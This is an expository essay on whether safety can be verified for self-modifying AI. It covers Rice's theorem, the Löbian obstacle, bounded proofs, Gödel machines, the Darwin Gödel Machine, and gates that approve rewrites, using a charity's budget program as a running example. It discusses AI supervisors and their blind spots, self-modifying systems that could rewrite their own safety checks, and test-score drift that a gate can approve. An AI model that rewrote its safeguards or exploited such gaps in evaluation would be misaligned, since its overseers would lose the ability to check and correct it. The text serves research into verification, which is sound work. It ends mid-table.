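Suppose the trustees have a proof that the current version is safe and want to know whether the next one will be. Gumbau Mezquita (2026) argues in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* that no algorithm can answer this in general. He describes self-modification as a computable function Φ that turns the text of any program x into the text of its next version, Φ(x).

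His theorem makes three assumptions:

- If two programs behave in the same way, their next versions also behave in the same way.
- Φ turns at least one safe program into an unsafe one.
- A program that never outputs anything is unsafe, and its next version is also unsafe.

Under these assumptions, no algorithm can decide, for every program x, whether x and Φ(x) have the same status (both safe or both unsafe). The proof applies Rice's theorem to the property "has the same status after the change". The first assumption makes this a behavioural property of x. The property is also non-trivial, because the second assumption provides a program without it and the third provides one with it.

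The third assumption does not fit the overdraft guarantee, since a program that never pays anyone never overdraws the account. The proof is easy to repair, though, because it only needs one program whose status changes and one whose status stays the same.

Gumbau Mezquita draws a much stronger conclusion, which he calls the Safety–Generality Dichotomy. He claims that no algorithm can decide whether a system's next version will be safe, even if we know the current one is, unless the system has stopped changing its behaviour. He argues that such a system is no longer general, so only narrow systems can have a lasting certificate of safety.

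This does not follow from the theorem, as his own example shows. In the example, a program counts as safe if it gives an output for every input. Φ turns any program into one that gives no output on any input except possibly 0. The next version is therefore never safe, and an algorithm that always answers "no" is correct for every safe program. Whether the safety status changes is still undecidable, but only because it changes exactly when the current version is safe, which is hard to tell.

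For some methods of self-modification, though not all, knowing that the current version is safe does not help decide whether the next version is safe. Suppose the current version makes no payments and only outputs the text of some program M. The change Φ replaces it with a version that runs M and, if M halts, overdraws the account. The current version is obviously safe, but the next version is safe only if M runs forever, and no algorithm can decide this for every M.

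A system can also keep changing its behaviour forever and remain provably safe. Suppose Φ may rewrite the routine that ranks invoices in any way, but always leaves the overdraft check outside the routine, where the routine cannot alter it. If the new routine outputs a payment larger than the balance, the check blocks it. If the routine runs forever, the program makes no payment. The same short proof shows that every version is safe, even if each one pays different invoices from the last.

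The theorem does not apply to this Φ, because this Φ never turns a safe program into an unsafe one. Gumbau Mezquita accepts that restricting Φ to certain permitted changes can avoid the impossibility, but describes this as "sacrificing some self-improvement capacity". In the example, the program loses only the ability to rewrite its overdraft check. Its ranking routine can still compute anything a program can compute.

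Whether the program is still general depends on the definition. Gumbau Mezquita treats unrestricted self-modification as part of what makes a system general, so under his definition a program that gives up any of this freedom is less general. But people usually call a system general if it can do many different kinds of task, and the theorems do not show that such a system must be able to rewrite its own safety checks.

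The overdraft guarantee is unusually easy to check, however, because the program can test each payment just before sending it. No one knows of a similar check for a goal such as "acts in the charity's interest". Certifying safety in that broader sense may be extremely difficult, but Rice's theorem does not show that it is impossible for a particular system. Gumbau Mezquita says his results do not imply that self-modifying systems are unsafe.

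### One AI system supervising another

If no automatic gate is good enough, designers could have a second AI system supervise the first. In one of several such proposals, AI safety via debate, two systems argue and a judge decides between them. Gumbau Mezquita argues that supervision cannot provide a lasting guarantee, whether the supervisor is weaker than the system it supervises or at least as capable.

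The first step of his argument about weaker supervisors is correct. It considers a supervisor that observes a system's outputs only on a fixed set of inputs. Suppose the supervisor tests the budget program on 10,000 piles of invoices. A rewrite could make the same payments on all of those piles but overdraw the account on another, and the supervisor would not notice.

But he extends the argument to every supervisor that finishes in a finite time, reasoning that it can inspect only a finite part of the system's behaviour. He overlooks supervisors that read the system's code. The overdraft proof covers infinitely many piles of invoices in a few lines, and a simple proof checker can verify it however complicated the ranking routine is. A supervisor can therefore be much less capable than the system and still prove some facts about all of the system's future behaviour.

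Gumbau Mezquita assumes that a supervisor at least as capable as the first system also modifies itself, so the trustees would need to know whether it will still supervise correctly after its next change. A third system could supervise the second, but the same question arises about the third, and however many levels are added, the system at the top has no supervisor.

This argument has two weaknesses. First, a capable supervisor doesn't need the ability to rewrite itself. The trustees can keep its code fixed, in which case the theorem about self-modification does not apply. Second, the theorem rules out only a method that works for all programs. The trustees want to know about one supervisor, and they may be able to prove something about it.

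A chain of supervisors is still only as reliable as the evidence for the one at the top. If the trustees have no reason to trust the top supervisor, adding another system they also have no reason to trust doesn't help. They need some other kind of evidence, such as a proof about the top supervisor's code or a design simple enough for people to check. This is true of any chain of checks and can be shown without Rice's theorem.

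### Can an agent certify that it is generally intelligent?

In *The Relativity of AGI*, Majumdar (2026) uses Rice's theorem to argue that an agent cannot certify its own general intelligence. He defines general intelligence relative to a set of tasks, how often each task comes up, a measure of performance, and limits on resources such as time and memory. He argues that meeting this definition is a non-trivial behavioural property, so no program can correctly decide it for all agents. He concludes that plans for repeated self-improvement are "ill-posed" if they rely on an agent certifying that it or its successor is generally intelligent.

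The result about self-certification concerns a procedure that judges every agent correctly, but an agent certifying itself only has to judge one. If an agent meets the definition and its code is clear enough for it to prove this, Majumdar's theorem does not rule out the proof, just as Rice's theorem does not rule out the overdraft proof.

The proof of the theorem also has a gap. Rice's theorem is about all programs, including those that run forever, but Majumdar considers only agents that stay within fixed resource limits. Rice's theorem does not automatically apply to a restricted set of programs. For example, it fails for the primitive recursive functions.

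His theorem fails in a simple case that his assumptions allow. Suppose there are 1,000 equally common tasks, and an agent counts as generally intelligent if it completes at least 900 of them, with an hour for each. Suppose also that neither the tasks nor the agents involve chance. Some agents meet this standard and others do not, so the property is non-trivial. But a program can decide whether any given agent meets it by running the agent on every task, which takes at most 1,000 hours. With infinitely many tasks the property might be undecidable, but that would need a separate proof.

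## Do the limits matter for machines with finite time and memory?

The theorems of Turing, Rice and Löb are about programs with unlimited memory and proofs of unlimited length. Real computers have neither, so one might object that the theorems do not apply to them.

Suppose a machine has n bits of memory and receives no data from outside. Its memory has 2ⁿ possible states, and each state determines the next. After 2ⁿ steps, the machine has either halted or returned to an earlier state, in which case it will repeat the same cycle forever. Anyone who can run it for 2ⁿ steps can therefore find out whether it halts. The budget program does receive data, but a checker can look for an overdraft in every state the program could reach with any invoices. This search also ends, because there are at most 2ⁿ states.

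Hibbard (2015), in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, argues that defining AI systems with only finite sets avoids the mathematical problems of infinite sets, and he considers finite sets adequate for a finite universe. He still expects it to be difficult to prove that an AI system is ethical, and proposes instead estimating the probability of failure and making it as small as possible.

### The cost of checking every state

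A machine with 300 bits of memory has about 2 × 10⁹⁰ states. A computer checking a billion states a second would need more than 10⁷³ years to check them all. Each additional bit doubles that time, and even the 41-character quine takes up more than 300 bits.

The checker needs far less memory than time. To find out whether a machine with n bits of state and no inputs halts, it needs n bits for a copy of the machine's state and about n more to count the steps. If the machine takes inputs, about n² bits are enough, by a theorem Walter Savitch proved in 1970.

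However, a checker for all machines of a given size can't be much smaller than those machines. Suppose a checker used far fewer than n bits and could correctly decide whether any given n-bit machine halts. Like the contrary agent, an n-bit machine could then contain the checker, run it on its own program, and do the opposite of what the checker predicted.

Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025) conclude from this, in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, that engineers need a larger computer to check any given one, and a still larger one to check that, so there is always a computer that nobody has checked.

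### Systems that are guaranteed to halt

Melo and colleagues propose using only AI systems that are guaranteed to halt. A simple neural network always halts because it performs a fixed number of arithmetic operations. If its input has L bits, a checker can run it on all 2ᴸ inputs and pass each result to a judge, a program that accepts or rejects an output given the input. They call the problem "decidable, though intractable". A 50-character message, at 8 bits per character, has more than 10¹²⁰ possible values.

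Loops can remove the guarantee that a system will stop. A language model that writes until it produces an end marker might never stop, so developers limit the number of steps. But a program that repeatedly calls the model can still run forever, even if each call ends. Melo and colleagues suggest a counter that forces the whole system into a final state after a set number of steps. The system should have few enough final states, perhaps 32, for specialists to examine each one.

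They also suggest subtracting from the agent's reward a penalty that grows with time until it exceeds any possible reward. This is weaker than the counter, which stops the system whatever the agent prefers. A penalty only gives the agent a reason to stop, so it works only if the agent maximises its reward and can shut itself down.

Melo and colleagues claim that a guarantee of halting makes other properties decidable. This is true when the input length is fixed, but not when the inputs are unlimited, because no method can decide, for every program that always halts, whether it will overdraw the account on any of infinitely many days. They acknowledge that a system that halts may still be misaligned.

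A more practical suggestion in the same paper is to run the judge on every output while the system is in use and replace any rejected output with a harmless one. Like the overdraft check, this works no matter how complicated the network is. The main difficulty, as Melo and colleagues say, is writing a judge that recognises bad outputs.

### PSPACE-hardness

A more efficient checker might not need to visit every state, but Gumbau Mezquita argues that no method is fast in every case, because the problem is PSPACE-hard.

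PSPACE is the class of yes-or-no problems that a program can solve using memory at most polynomial in the length n of the question, such as n² or n³, however long it takes. A problem is PSPACE-hard if one can translate every problem in PSPACE into it quickly, meaning in polynomial time. A fast method for a PSPACE-hard problem would therefore solve every problem in PSPACE fast. Most computer scientists believe that no such method exists, but nobody has proved it.

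Checking for overdrafts is PSPACE-hard. For any problem in PSPACE, we can write a budget program that solves it within the permitted memory and overdraws the account if the answer is yes. A fast method of checking such programs for overdrafts would therefore give us a fast way to solve the original problem.

Gumbau Mezquita gives the example of chess, which has about 10⁴⁴ positions. Working backwards from finished games would in principle find the best move in each position, but at a billion positions a second it would take about 3 × 10²⁷ years. He adds that chess on N by N boards is PSPACE-complete (both PSPACE-hard and in PSPACE), which is correct if the rules suitably limit the length of a game. Aviezri Fraenkel and David Lichtenstein proved in 1981 that without such a limit the problem requires exponential time. Their result is stronger because it does not depend on an unproved assumption.

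If PSPACE contains problems with no polynomial-time solution, then some safety checks take more than polynomial time. He overstates this when he writes that they take exponential time, because the assumption doesn't rule out growth rates between polynomial and exponential.

PSPACE-hardness also describes how the required computation grows across an infinite family of questions, so it does not imply that any particular question is hard. For example, the proof that the budget program never overdraws the account takes a few lines whether the computer has 300 bits of memory or 300 billion.

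### Trakhtenbrot's theorem

Gumbau Mezquita concedes that exhaustive search can settle any question about a single finite system. He argues that this is not enough for a system that modifies itself, because it may end up running on different hardware, and its guarantee would have to hold for every finite configuration. His argument relies on a theorem that Boris Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950.

The theorem is about structures, which are collections of objects with relations between them, such as a set of invoices with the relation "is due before". A first-order sentence describes the objects using words such as "every", "some", "and" and "not". Some sentences are true in every finite structure but not in every infinite one. For example, any finite queue has a last member, but the sequence of whole numbers has none.

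Trakhtenbrot showed that no program can list all the first-order sentences that are true in every finite structure. The proof uses the halting problem:

1. For any program M, one can write a sentence φ that describes a complete record of a run of M. It states that the record starts correctly, that each step follows from the last by M's rules, and that M halts at some step.
2. If M halts, the record of its run is a finite structure in which φ is true. If M runs forever, φ is false in every finite structure.
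3. So "not φ" is true in every finite structure exactly when M runs forever.
4. Suppose a program could list all the sentences that are true in every finite structure. To decide whether M halts, one could run M while watching the list. Eventually, either M would halt or "not φ" would appear.
5. This would solve the halting problem, so no program can produce the list.

Including infinite structures makes the task easier. By Gödel's completeness theorem, every first-order sentence that is true in all structures has a proof, so a program can list these sentences by listing proofs.

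Trakhtenbrot's theorem rules out a general method for certifying systems on hardware of every finite size, but the trustees may not need one. If they know that the budget program will never have more than a terabyte of memory, only finitely many configurations are possible, so the question is decidable. The theorem also doesn't rule out a proof about a particular program that covers all sizes, as the overdraft proof does.

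The objection is therefore right that questions about a machine's behaviour are decidable once its memory has a known limit. This helps very little in practice, because exhaustive search is too slow for almost any useful machine, and a short proof about a well-understood program would work just as well without the limit. Gumbau Mezquita describes the remaining choice as a trilemma, in which no general checker can be sound, complete and fast at once. The trustees' gate accepts only versions with an easily found overdraft check, so it is not complete.

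### Proofs with a length limit

An agent with limited time can find only proofs up to some length. Let □ₙφ mean "φ has a proof of at most n symbols". For any particular n and φ, Peano arithmetic proves □ₙφ → φ:

- If φ has a proof of at most n symbols, Peano arithmetic proves φ, so it also proves the conditional.
- If φ has no such proof, a machine can confirm this by checking every text of up to n symbols. Peano arithmetic can reproduce the check and prove that □ₙφ is false, and the conditional follows.

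Löb's theorem does not stop a theory from proving that its own short proofs are reliable, but a proof that checks every short text would be too long to write out. With an alphabet of 100 symbols, there are 10²⁰⁰⁰ texts of 1,000 symbols.

Pavel Pudlák showed in 1986 that there is a much shorter way. Let Con(n) mean "no proof of at most n symbols ends in a contradiction". For theories such as Peano arithmetic, the length of the shortest proof of Con(n) is at most polynomial in n. Tarski's theorem says that such a theory cannot define truth for all its own sentences, but it can define truth for sentences up to a given complexity. This is enough because a proof of n symbols contains no sentence longer than n symbols. The theory can then show that the axioms are true and that each rule derives only true sentences from true ones, so no proof of this length ends in a contradiction.

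There is also a limit on how short the proof can be. As Duclaux and colleagues report, Harvey Friedman, in unpublished work from 1979, and Pudlák showed that it needs at least n^ε symbols, for some fixed ε above 0. The argument is a version of Gödel's with lengths added:

1. Let G be the sentence "G has no proof of at most k symbols".
2. Suppose G had such a proof. The theory could then prove that G has one, which contradicts G. Reproducing the check of a k-symbol proof takes a polynomial number of symbols, say kᶜ, so the theory would have a contradiction of roughly that length.
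3. Con(kᶜ) therefore implies G, and the theory can prove this implication in few symbols.
4. If the theory could prove Con(kᶜ) in far fewer than k symbols, it could also prove G in fewer than k symbols. But then G would be false, and the theory would be inconsistent.
5. So a consistent theory needs roughly k symbols or more to prove Con(kᶜ). If n = kᶜ, this is n to the power 1/c.

Bounded self-trust is therefore possible, but the proofs it requires may be too long for an agent to have as much of it as it needs. Suppose, for illustration, that it takes 10n symbols to prove that proofs of n symbols are reliable. A budget program that can handle proofs of a billion symbols could then approve a successor limited to 100 million, which could approve one limited to 10 million. The ninth successor would be limited to a single symbol. This resembles the line of successors that reason in weaker and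 weaker theories, except that here the limit on proof length shrinks. The shrinking limit also works against self-improvement, since a successor with a faster computer would benefit from using longer proofs.

The limit would not have to shrink like this if a theory could prove Con(n) in about n symbols or fewer. Duclaux and colleagues say that, as far as they know, it is still open whether a proof of about n symbols exists.

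The question arises even for simple programs. Suppose FairBot, which searches for proofs of up to k symbols, meets a program that cooperates with everyone except one blacklisted opponent. The other program searches for a proof of up to k symbols that its opponent is the blacklisted one, and cooperates if it finds none. FairBot is not blacklisted, so the other program cooperates. But to cooperate, FairBot must prove in at most k symbols that this search fails, and nobody knows whether it can. Nine of the 78 pairings of programs that Duclaux and colleagues analysed depend on questions of this kind.

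An agent that searches for proofs up to a fixed length cannot always prove, within that length, that the search will fail. Suppose the budget program looks for a proof, of at most k symbols, that it will wait. It pays if it finds one and waits otherwise. A sound theory contains no such proof, because finding it would make the program pay. The program therefore waits, but the theory cannot prove this within k symbols.

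### The bounded Löb theorem

Critch's bounded Löb theorem is a counterpart of Löb's theorem for an agent that wants a single argument covering every proof length. Let φ(k) be a statement about the number k. Suppose a theory proves, in a single general proof, that for all k above some number, if φ(k) has a proof of at most k symbols, then φ(k) is true. Then for every sufficiently large k, φ(k) has a proof of at most k symbols.

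So a theory can prove each case of its bounded self-trust, but it can prove all the cases together only for statements it can prove anyway. The same gap between proving each case and proving the general statement appears with Goodstein sequences.

Critch used this to show that two copies of FairBot with the same, sufficiently high limit on proof length cooperate. If a proof of at most k symbols shows that they cooperate, both copies find it and cooperate. The theory can prove this for every k in a single argument.

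Critch assumed that a theory can verify one of its own proofs with another proof whose length is proportional to the first. Duclaux and colleagues prove a weaker bound for Peano arithmetic with names for the two actions, in which the length of the verification grows at most as a polynomial of degree 16. Ignoring constants, this allows up to 10⁴⁸ symbols to verify a proof of 1,000 symbols, although the actual length may be much shorter. The weaker bound is enough because the only proofs that need verifying in the argument are extremely short compared with k. Proving the bound took 96,000 of the roughly 159,000 lines in their Lean code. AI systems wrote most of the code, and Lean checked it.

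The proof shows that a large enough k exists but does not give its value, so the theorem does not establish that two FairBots with a limit of a billion symbols would cooperate.

Some results hold for every search limit. One is the outcome when FairBot plays its mirror image, a program that defects if it proves that its opponent will defect, and otherwise cooperates. In the system that Duclaux and colleagues use, swapping the words "cooperate" and "defect" throughout a proof gives another valid proof of the same length. The two programs' searches therefore both succeed or both fail, and in either case the programs take opposite actions. FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it, so FairBot defects and its mirror image cooperates.

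### Would real systems face the Löbian obstacle?

In 2013, researchers working on the Löbian obstacle debated its practical importance online with a critic who had worked on machine learning and program verification. The critic argued that people can predict their own and each other's behaviour fairly reliably, even though the same logical difficulties seem to apply to them, and asked why an AI system should be different.

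The critic also compared the obstacle to Rice's theorem, which has not prevented engineers from verifying useful programs. A system that rewrites itself can choose changes that are easy to check. For example, it could divide the world's possible states into a finite number of groups and list every move between groups that a new version might cause, though the list may also include moves that never happen. If no sequence of listed moves leads to a bad group, the new version is safe. For the budget program, the groups might be "balance below zero", "balance from zero to $1,000" and "balance above $1,000".

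A defender replied that the comparison misses the point because the obstacle comes from the system's inability to prove that its own proofs are reliable, a belief its designer relies on, and not from the difficulty of judging arbitrary programs. The defender also doubted that detailed checks would be enough over a long series of versions. The first version can't examine the design of the millionth, which a much smarter intermediate version will have built using principles the first does not understand.

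The defender agreed that ordinary human reasoning does not run into the obstacle, but thought it too unreliable for this purpose. The defender's example was a computer simulation of the critic's brain that tries to become much more intelligent, through billions of small changes, without losing its values. The defender expected it either to make a disastrous mistake or to stop early because it could not be confident enough in each change. Formal proofs were the only method the defender knew of that could provide that confidence.

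The agent needs very high confidence in each change. For a billion independent changes to have a 99% chance of all going well, each can have only about a one in 100 billion chance of failing.

The defender summarized their disagreement as whether some form of reasoning could be more like human reasoning than formal logic and still be safe enough, and the critic largely accepted this summary. The defender thought such reasoning possible but unlikely. The critic also wanted to see a concrete system that ran into the obstacle. The defender could offer only simplified models, since nobody knew how to write a generally intelligent program.

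Another participant's example helps to separate the two positions. A robot bakes cakes in a box that also contains a puppy and a button that would kill the puppy. A safety module blocks any action that might press the button, and the robot may rewrite its own code if the module approves. The module can approve replacing a slow method of sorting a list with a faster one without trusting any future proofs, because it only has to show that both methods always produce the same sorted list. The obstacle arises if the robot tries to replace the safety module with one that will rely on its own proofs to approve actions.

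The defender's argument about confidence is therefore strongest for changes to the safety checks. The calculation for a billion changes assumes that each one carries its own risk of disaster. If the budget program can rewrite only its ranking routine, and the overdraft check outside that routine stays unchanged, a billion rewrites are no more likely to overdraw the account than one.

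## What can designers verify about a system that changes itself?

A fixed overdraft check protects the charity's account, but it does not tell the trustees whether a rewritten budget program is any better than the old one. It also doesn't help with changes to the check itself. Designers can ask for several other kinds of evidence before they adopt a change, and each kind has a cost:

| What designers require | What they get | What they give up |
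|---|---|---|
| A proof that the change is useful | Every change is an improvement, if the axioms are true | Improvements that nobody can prove |
| A proof that the change preserves some property | Every version has the property | Assurance that the change is useful |
| A good score on tests | Evidence about tasks like those in the tests | Any guarantee about other tasks |
| A higher score within a time limit | A correct comparison of those scores | Anything the program does after the limit |
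| Enough correct answers from a teacher to settle a rule | Correct answers on every input | Rules outside a family known in advance |
| A written safety argument that people review | A judgement with stated reasons | Certainty |

### Proving that a change is useful

*Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes a program that rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite is worthwhile. The program starts with a problem solver, such as a routine that pays invoices, and a second routine that searches for proofs. It may eventually rewrite both.

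The machine has a utility function, which is typically the total reward it can expect from now until the end of its life. The budget program might get one point for each invoice it pays on time. The machine also has axioms that describe:

- how each instruction changes the computer's memory;
- what each action costs and which inputs count as rewards;
- what the designer knows about the environment, such as how often invoices arrive;
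- the machine's initial software, which it can contain in full for the same reason that a quine can print itself;
- the utility function, and ordinary arithmetic and probability theory.

The proof searcher then works as follows:

1. It writes a candidate program, called a switchprog, and a proof. It can add a line to the proof only by copying an axiom, applying a rule of inference to earlier lines, or recording what some part of the memory currently contains.
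2. It checks whether the last line is a target theorem. This is a statement that starting the switchprog at a certain time gives higher utility than continuing with the current software.
3. If so, and if that time has not passed, it hands control to the switchprog, which may rewrite any of the software, including the proof searcher.

This machine will not make a small improvement if waiting for a larger one would be better, because the target theorem would then be false. Continuing with the current software includes continuing to search, so its utility already allows for better rewrites that the machine would find later. Schmidhuber concludes that every change the machine makes is "globally optimal", in the sense that making it is better than waiting for another.

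His theorem assumes only that the axioms are consistent. But a machine with consistent axioms, one of which falsely states that donations double every month, might prove that it should adopt a version that spends the whole balance today. The axioms also have to be sound, at least for claims about utility, and the machine cannot prove that they are.

Schmidhuber suggests that some target theorems are easy to prove. For example, doubling the speed of a subroutine in the proof searcher may clearly be worth the moment the rewrite takes, even if nobody can calculate its exact utility. This argument is convincing if the machine spends the saved time on a task such as paying invoices. If the only benefit is finding later rewrites sooner, the machine has to prove that those rewrites will be good, and it then faces the Löbian obstacle.

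The search for a proof can also take far too long. Schmidhuber's searcher tries all possible proof-writing programs, giving longer programs a smaller share of the time. Suppose the programming language has 10 instructions, and the shortest program that writes a useful proof has 20 instructions and runs for 20 steps. That program gets about 1 in 10²⁰ of the search time, so the search takes on the order of 2 × 10²¹ steps, or more than 60,000 years at a billion steps a second. Schmidhuber calls the search optimal only in the sense that this slowdown factor of about 10²⁰ stays the same as the problems get harder.

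Even with unlimited time, the machine has to ignore improvements that it cannot prove. The halting problem explains why every sound proof-checking gate misses infinitely many under the score that Moser and colleagues use:

1. Let q be a program that always outputs 1. Changing from p to q is an improvement exactly when p does not output 1 on input 0.
2. A program can list every change that the gate accepts, by going through all possible proofs.
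3. Suppose the gate missed only finitely many improvements. Adding those to the list by hand would give a complete list of improvements.
4. To find out whether some program M halts, let p be the program that runs M and then outputs 1. Run M while watching the list. Either M halts, or the change from p to q appears on the list, which means that M runs forever.
5. This would solve the halting problem, so the gate must miss infinitely many improvements.

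The argument relies on counting improvements over all possible old versions, but a Gödel machine starts from only one. Schmidhuber also argues that the infinite sets of inputs in Rice's theorem hardly matter to a machine that will only ever deal with a limited number of events. A more serious problem for the charity is that the value of a new donation forecast depends on how donors behave, and nobody has reliable axioms for that.

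### Changes that carry a proof of safety

A proof is often easier to find if it only has to show that a change preserves some property. Amin (2026), in *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection*, proposes this kind of proof for programs that alter themselves while running.

Some experimental programming languages have long allowed a program to change its own interpreter, the program that runs it. This made programs very hard to reason about. In one such setting, Mitchell Wand showed that two pieces of code are interchangeable in every context only if they are identical except for the names of their variables. Even replacing "1 + 2" with "3" could change what a program does, since another part of the program might inspect the text.

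Amin thinks two developments make it worth trying again. Small programs that check proofs, such as the one at the core of Lean, have become practical for large systems, and language models can now propose a change together with its proof. Nobody has to trust the model, because the checker rejects incorrect proofs.

Her main example is a small language whose interpreter has a rule for applying a function to its arguments. The expression (+ 1 2) applies addition to 1 and 2 and gives 3. The expression (2 3 4) originally has no useful meaning, because 2 is not a function. A program proposes a new rule under which applying a number means multiplying by it, so (2 3 4) gives 24. The proposal includes a proof that the new interpreter is a conservative extension of the old one, which means roughly that everything that worked before still gives the same result. Lean checks the proof, and the gate admits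 the change.

Another proposed change would double every numerical result. Since (+ 1 2) would then give 6, the change cannot be proved to be a conservative extension, and the gate rejects it before it takes effect.

Unlike a Gödel machine, this gate needs no axioms about rewards or the outside world. But it accepts useless changes, as long as they don't break what already works. Preserving old results is also a poor requirement for a program that makes mistakes. If the budget program ranks invoices badly, the gate would reject any correction, because it would change existing behaviour. The trustees could choose a different requirement, such as a proof that the new version never overdraws the account. Amin's proposal allows this, and it also allows weaker evidence than proof, such as a record of a trial run in an isolated environment.

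The requirement can also change. Amin's language has a tower of interpreters, each of which runs the one below. A program can change a gate's rules only if the change passes the gate one level up. This controls changes to the rules, but the trustees still have to decide what the higher gate should require. Amin lists several open questions, including which combinations of system and gate cannot work.

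### Testing changes instead of proving them

Schmidhuber argues that if a rewrite has no proof of its usefulness, people can't do much about it either. Yet programmers regularly adopt changes without proof after testing them. In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) describe a self-improving system they built that does the same. They consider it impossible in practice to prove that most changes help. For example, a new testing tool might help a coding agent in one setting and confuse it in another.

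Each agent in their system consists of Python code around a language model. The agents can rewrite the code but not the model. The first agent has only two tools, one that runs commands and one that views and edits files. The system keeps an archive of agents and repeats these steps:

1. It picks a parent from the archive. It favours agents with high scores and few offspring, but every agent has some chance.
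2. The parent reads the records of its own test results, proposes a new feature, and adds it to a copy of its own code.
3. The system tests the new agent on programming tasks. It starts with 10 tasks and adds more if the agent does well.
4. It adds the new agent to the archive if the agent runs and can still edit code.

The system ran for 80 rounds on each of two collections of tasks. SWE-bench Verified consists of Python tasks that may require changes to several files, and Polyglot covers several programming languages. A run on SWE-bench took about two weeks. The best agents solved the following percentages of tasks:

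| Test | First agent | Best agent found |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench | 20.0% | 50.0% |
| Polyglot, 50 tasks used during the run | 14.0% | 38.0% |
| Polyglot, all tasks | 14.2% | 30.7% |
| SWE-bench, with the model changed to Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0% | 59.5% |
| SWE-bench, with the model changed to o3-mini | 23.0% | 33.0% |
| Polyglot, using the best agent from the SWE-bench run | 14.2% | 28.9% |
| SWE-bench, using the best agent from the Polyglot run | 20.0% | 24.5% |

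The agents found some sensible improvements, such as replacing a single piece of text instead of a whole file, and making several attempts and choosing the best. The last four rows are the best evidence that these improvements are real, because the system had not selected the agents for how well they did with those models or on those tests. Zhang and colleagues also ran one version in which the agent that makes the changes never improves and another with no archive, and both did worse than the full system.

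The two Polyglot scores show a weakness of selecting agents by test score. The best agent solved 38.0% of the 50 tasks used during the run but only 30.7% of the full set. With only 50 tasks, each worth two percentage points, picking the highest score tends to favour an agent that was lucky. A charity that tested 80 new budget programs on the same 50 piles of invoices should also expect the winner to do somewhat worse on new invoices.

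The archive can keep agents that score lower than their parents. Twice during the SWE-bench run, a new agent scored lower than its parent but led to a later agent that beat all its predecessors. A rule that accepted only improvements would have discarded both lower-scoring agents. Keeping weaker agents is reasonable in an isolated experiment, where a bad one wastes only computing time. It is riskier in a budget program that is already making payments.

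Zhang and colleagues warn that if the tests leave out something important, such as safety, repeated self-improvement could make the problem worse with each version. They ran the agents in isolated environments with time limits and kept a record of every change. The agents couldn't change the archive or the rule for choosing parents. Zhang and colleagues report no sign of harmful behaviour.

Later systems differ in what they select for and what they leave fixed. The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which guides its search by a measure of clades, each made up of an agent and all its descendants. An agent with a mediocre score may therefore still be worth developing. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) reports that Hyperagents also makes the procedure for modifying agents editable. This gives the system more ways to improve but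 leaves its designers fewer fixed parts to rely on.

### What a time limit makes possible

Moser and colleagues' first two theorems rule out gates and searches that are always right about what programs would do with unlimited time. Their Theorem 3 shows that a search can be always right about a more modest question. It needs three limits:

- T, the number of steps for which it runs each program;
- B, the number of proposals it considers;
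- a limit on the number of steps that producing each proposal may take.

The bounded score of a program is 1 if it outputs 1 on input 0 within T steps, and 0 otherwise. The search runs the old version and then each proposal, for up to T steps each. It returns the first proposal with a higher bounded score than the old version, or "none" if it finds no such proposal. The search always halts, and if all B proposals arrive in time and at least one has a higher bounded score, it finds one.

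For example, with T = 1,000,000 and 100 proposals, the search simulates at most 101 million steps of the programs it compares. The limits can be fixed numbers or depend on the old version and the source of the proposals, as long as the search can calculate them before it starts.

The candidate that defeated every gate in Theorem 1 ran the gate on itself and did the opposite of what the gate's decision called for. Moser and colleagues point out that this no longer works, because the gate takes too long to run. If such a candidate finished in t steps, within the limit, the gate inside it would have to simulate all t steps, and the candidate would need a few more to act on the decision. It would take more than t steps, which is a contradiction. So the candidate doesn't finish within the limit, its bounded score is 0, and the gate correctly rejects it.

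If the candidate keeps running, the gate inside it eventually reaches its own limit and rejects the candidate, which then outputs 1. With unlimited time, the candidate is an improvement that the gate missed, as Theorem 1 implies. The time limit is consistent with that theorem because it lets the gate be right about a different score, one that ignores everything after step T.

The same method works for agents that interact with an environment, but the conditions are stricter. It requires finitely many possible actions and observations, a fixed number of rounds, a time limit for each round, and probabilities and rewards that a program can calculate as exact fractions. The gate can then work through every possible history and compare the average rewards. With 10 possible observations in each of 20 rounds, there can be 10²⁰ histories, so in practice designers would have to sample them and accept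 some error. If a program can only approximate the rewards, it may be impossible to decide which of two averages is larger. The gate can still accept a change when it can prove from the approximation that the gain exceeds a set margin.

### Four improvements that halve the true score

A gate can be right about the bounded score every time and still approve a series of changes that makes a program worse. Moser and colleagues prove this with a construction. To illustrate it, suppose a program gets a point for each of eight tasks it completes correctly. The bounded score, which the gate uses, counts only tasks completed within a time limit, while the true score has no time limit.

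The first version completes all eight tasks, but takes slightly too long on each. Every update makes one task fast enough to count and makes the program fail at another that it used to complete slowly:

| Version | Fast and correct | Slow but correct | Wrong | Measured score | True score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 8 |
| After update 1 | 1 | 6 | 1 | 1 | 7 |
| After update 2 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 6 |
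| After update 3 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| After update 4 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

The gate approves every update because the measured score rises by 1 each time. It cannot detect the failures because tasks the program completes too late and tasks it gets wrong both add nothing to the score. Nobody is trying to deceive the gate, and none of the programs refers to itself.

Moser and colleagues recommend periodically repeating the evaluation with a longer limit. If the limit is long enough for the slow tasks, the original version scores 8 and the latest scores 4, which exposes the loss. Designers can then restore the original if they kept a copy, as the Darwin Gödel Machine does in its archive. It is still an open question how fast the true score could fall if the source of the proposals adapted to the schedule of longer tests.

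The example is deliberately extreme, since a real update does not have to lose a slow success for each fast one it gains. But the problem applies to any property the tests leave out, not only speed. A budget program could score higher each month for paying invoices on time while getting worse at spotting fraudulent ones.

### When an agent can stop asking its teacher

Drift is possible because a test covers only part of what the designers care about, but in some cases a few well-chosen questions can settle all of it. Lu (2026), in *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents*, studies an agent that learns a yes-or-no rule from a teacher who is always right, and asks when the designers can safely remove the teacher.

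In Lu's example, the rule depends only on the last three binary digits of a number, which count its ones, twos and fours. The true rule answers "yes" if the ones digit and the twos digit differ. The agent has asked about the numbers 3, 5 and 6, and its answers agree with the teacher's. But another rule, which answers "yes" if the fours digit is 1, would have passed the same test:

| Number | Ones, twos, fours | Do the ones and twos digits differ? | Is the fours digit 1? |
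|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1, 1, 0 | no | no |
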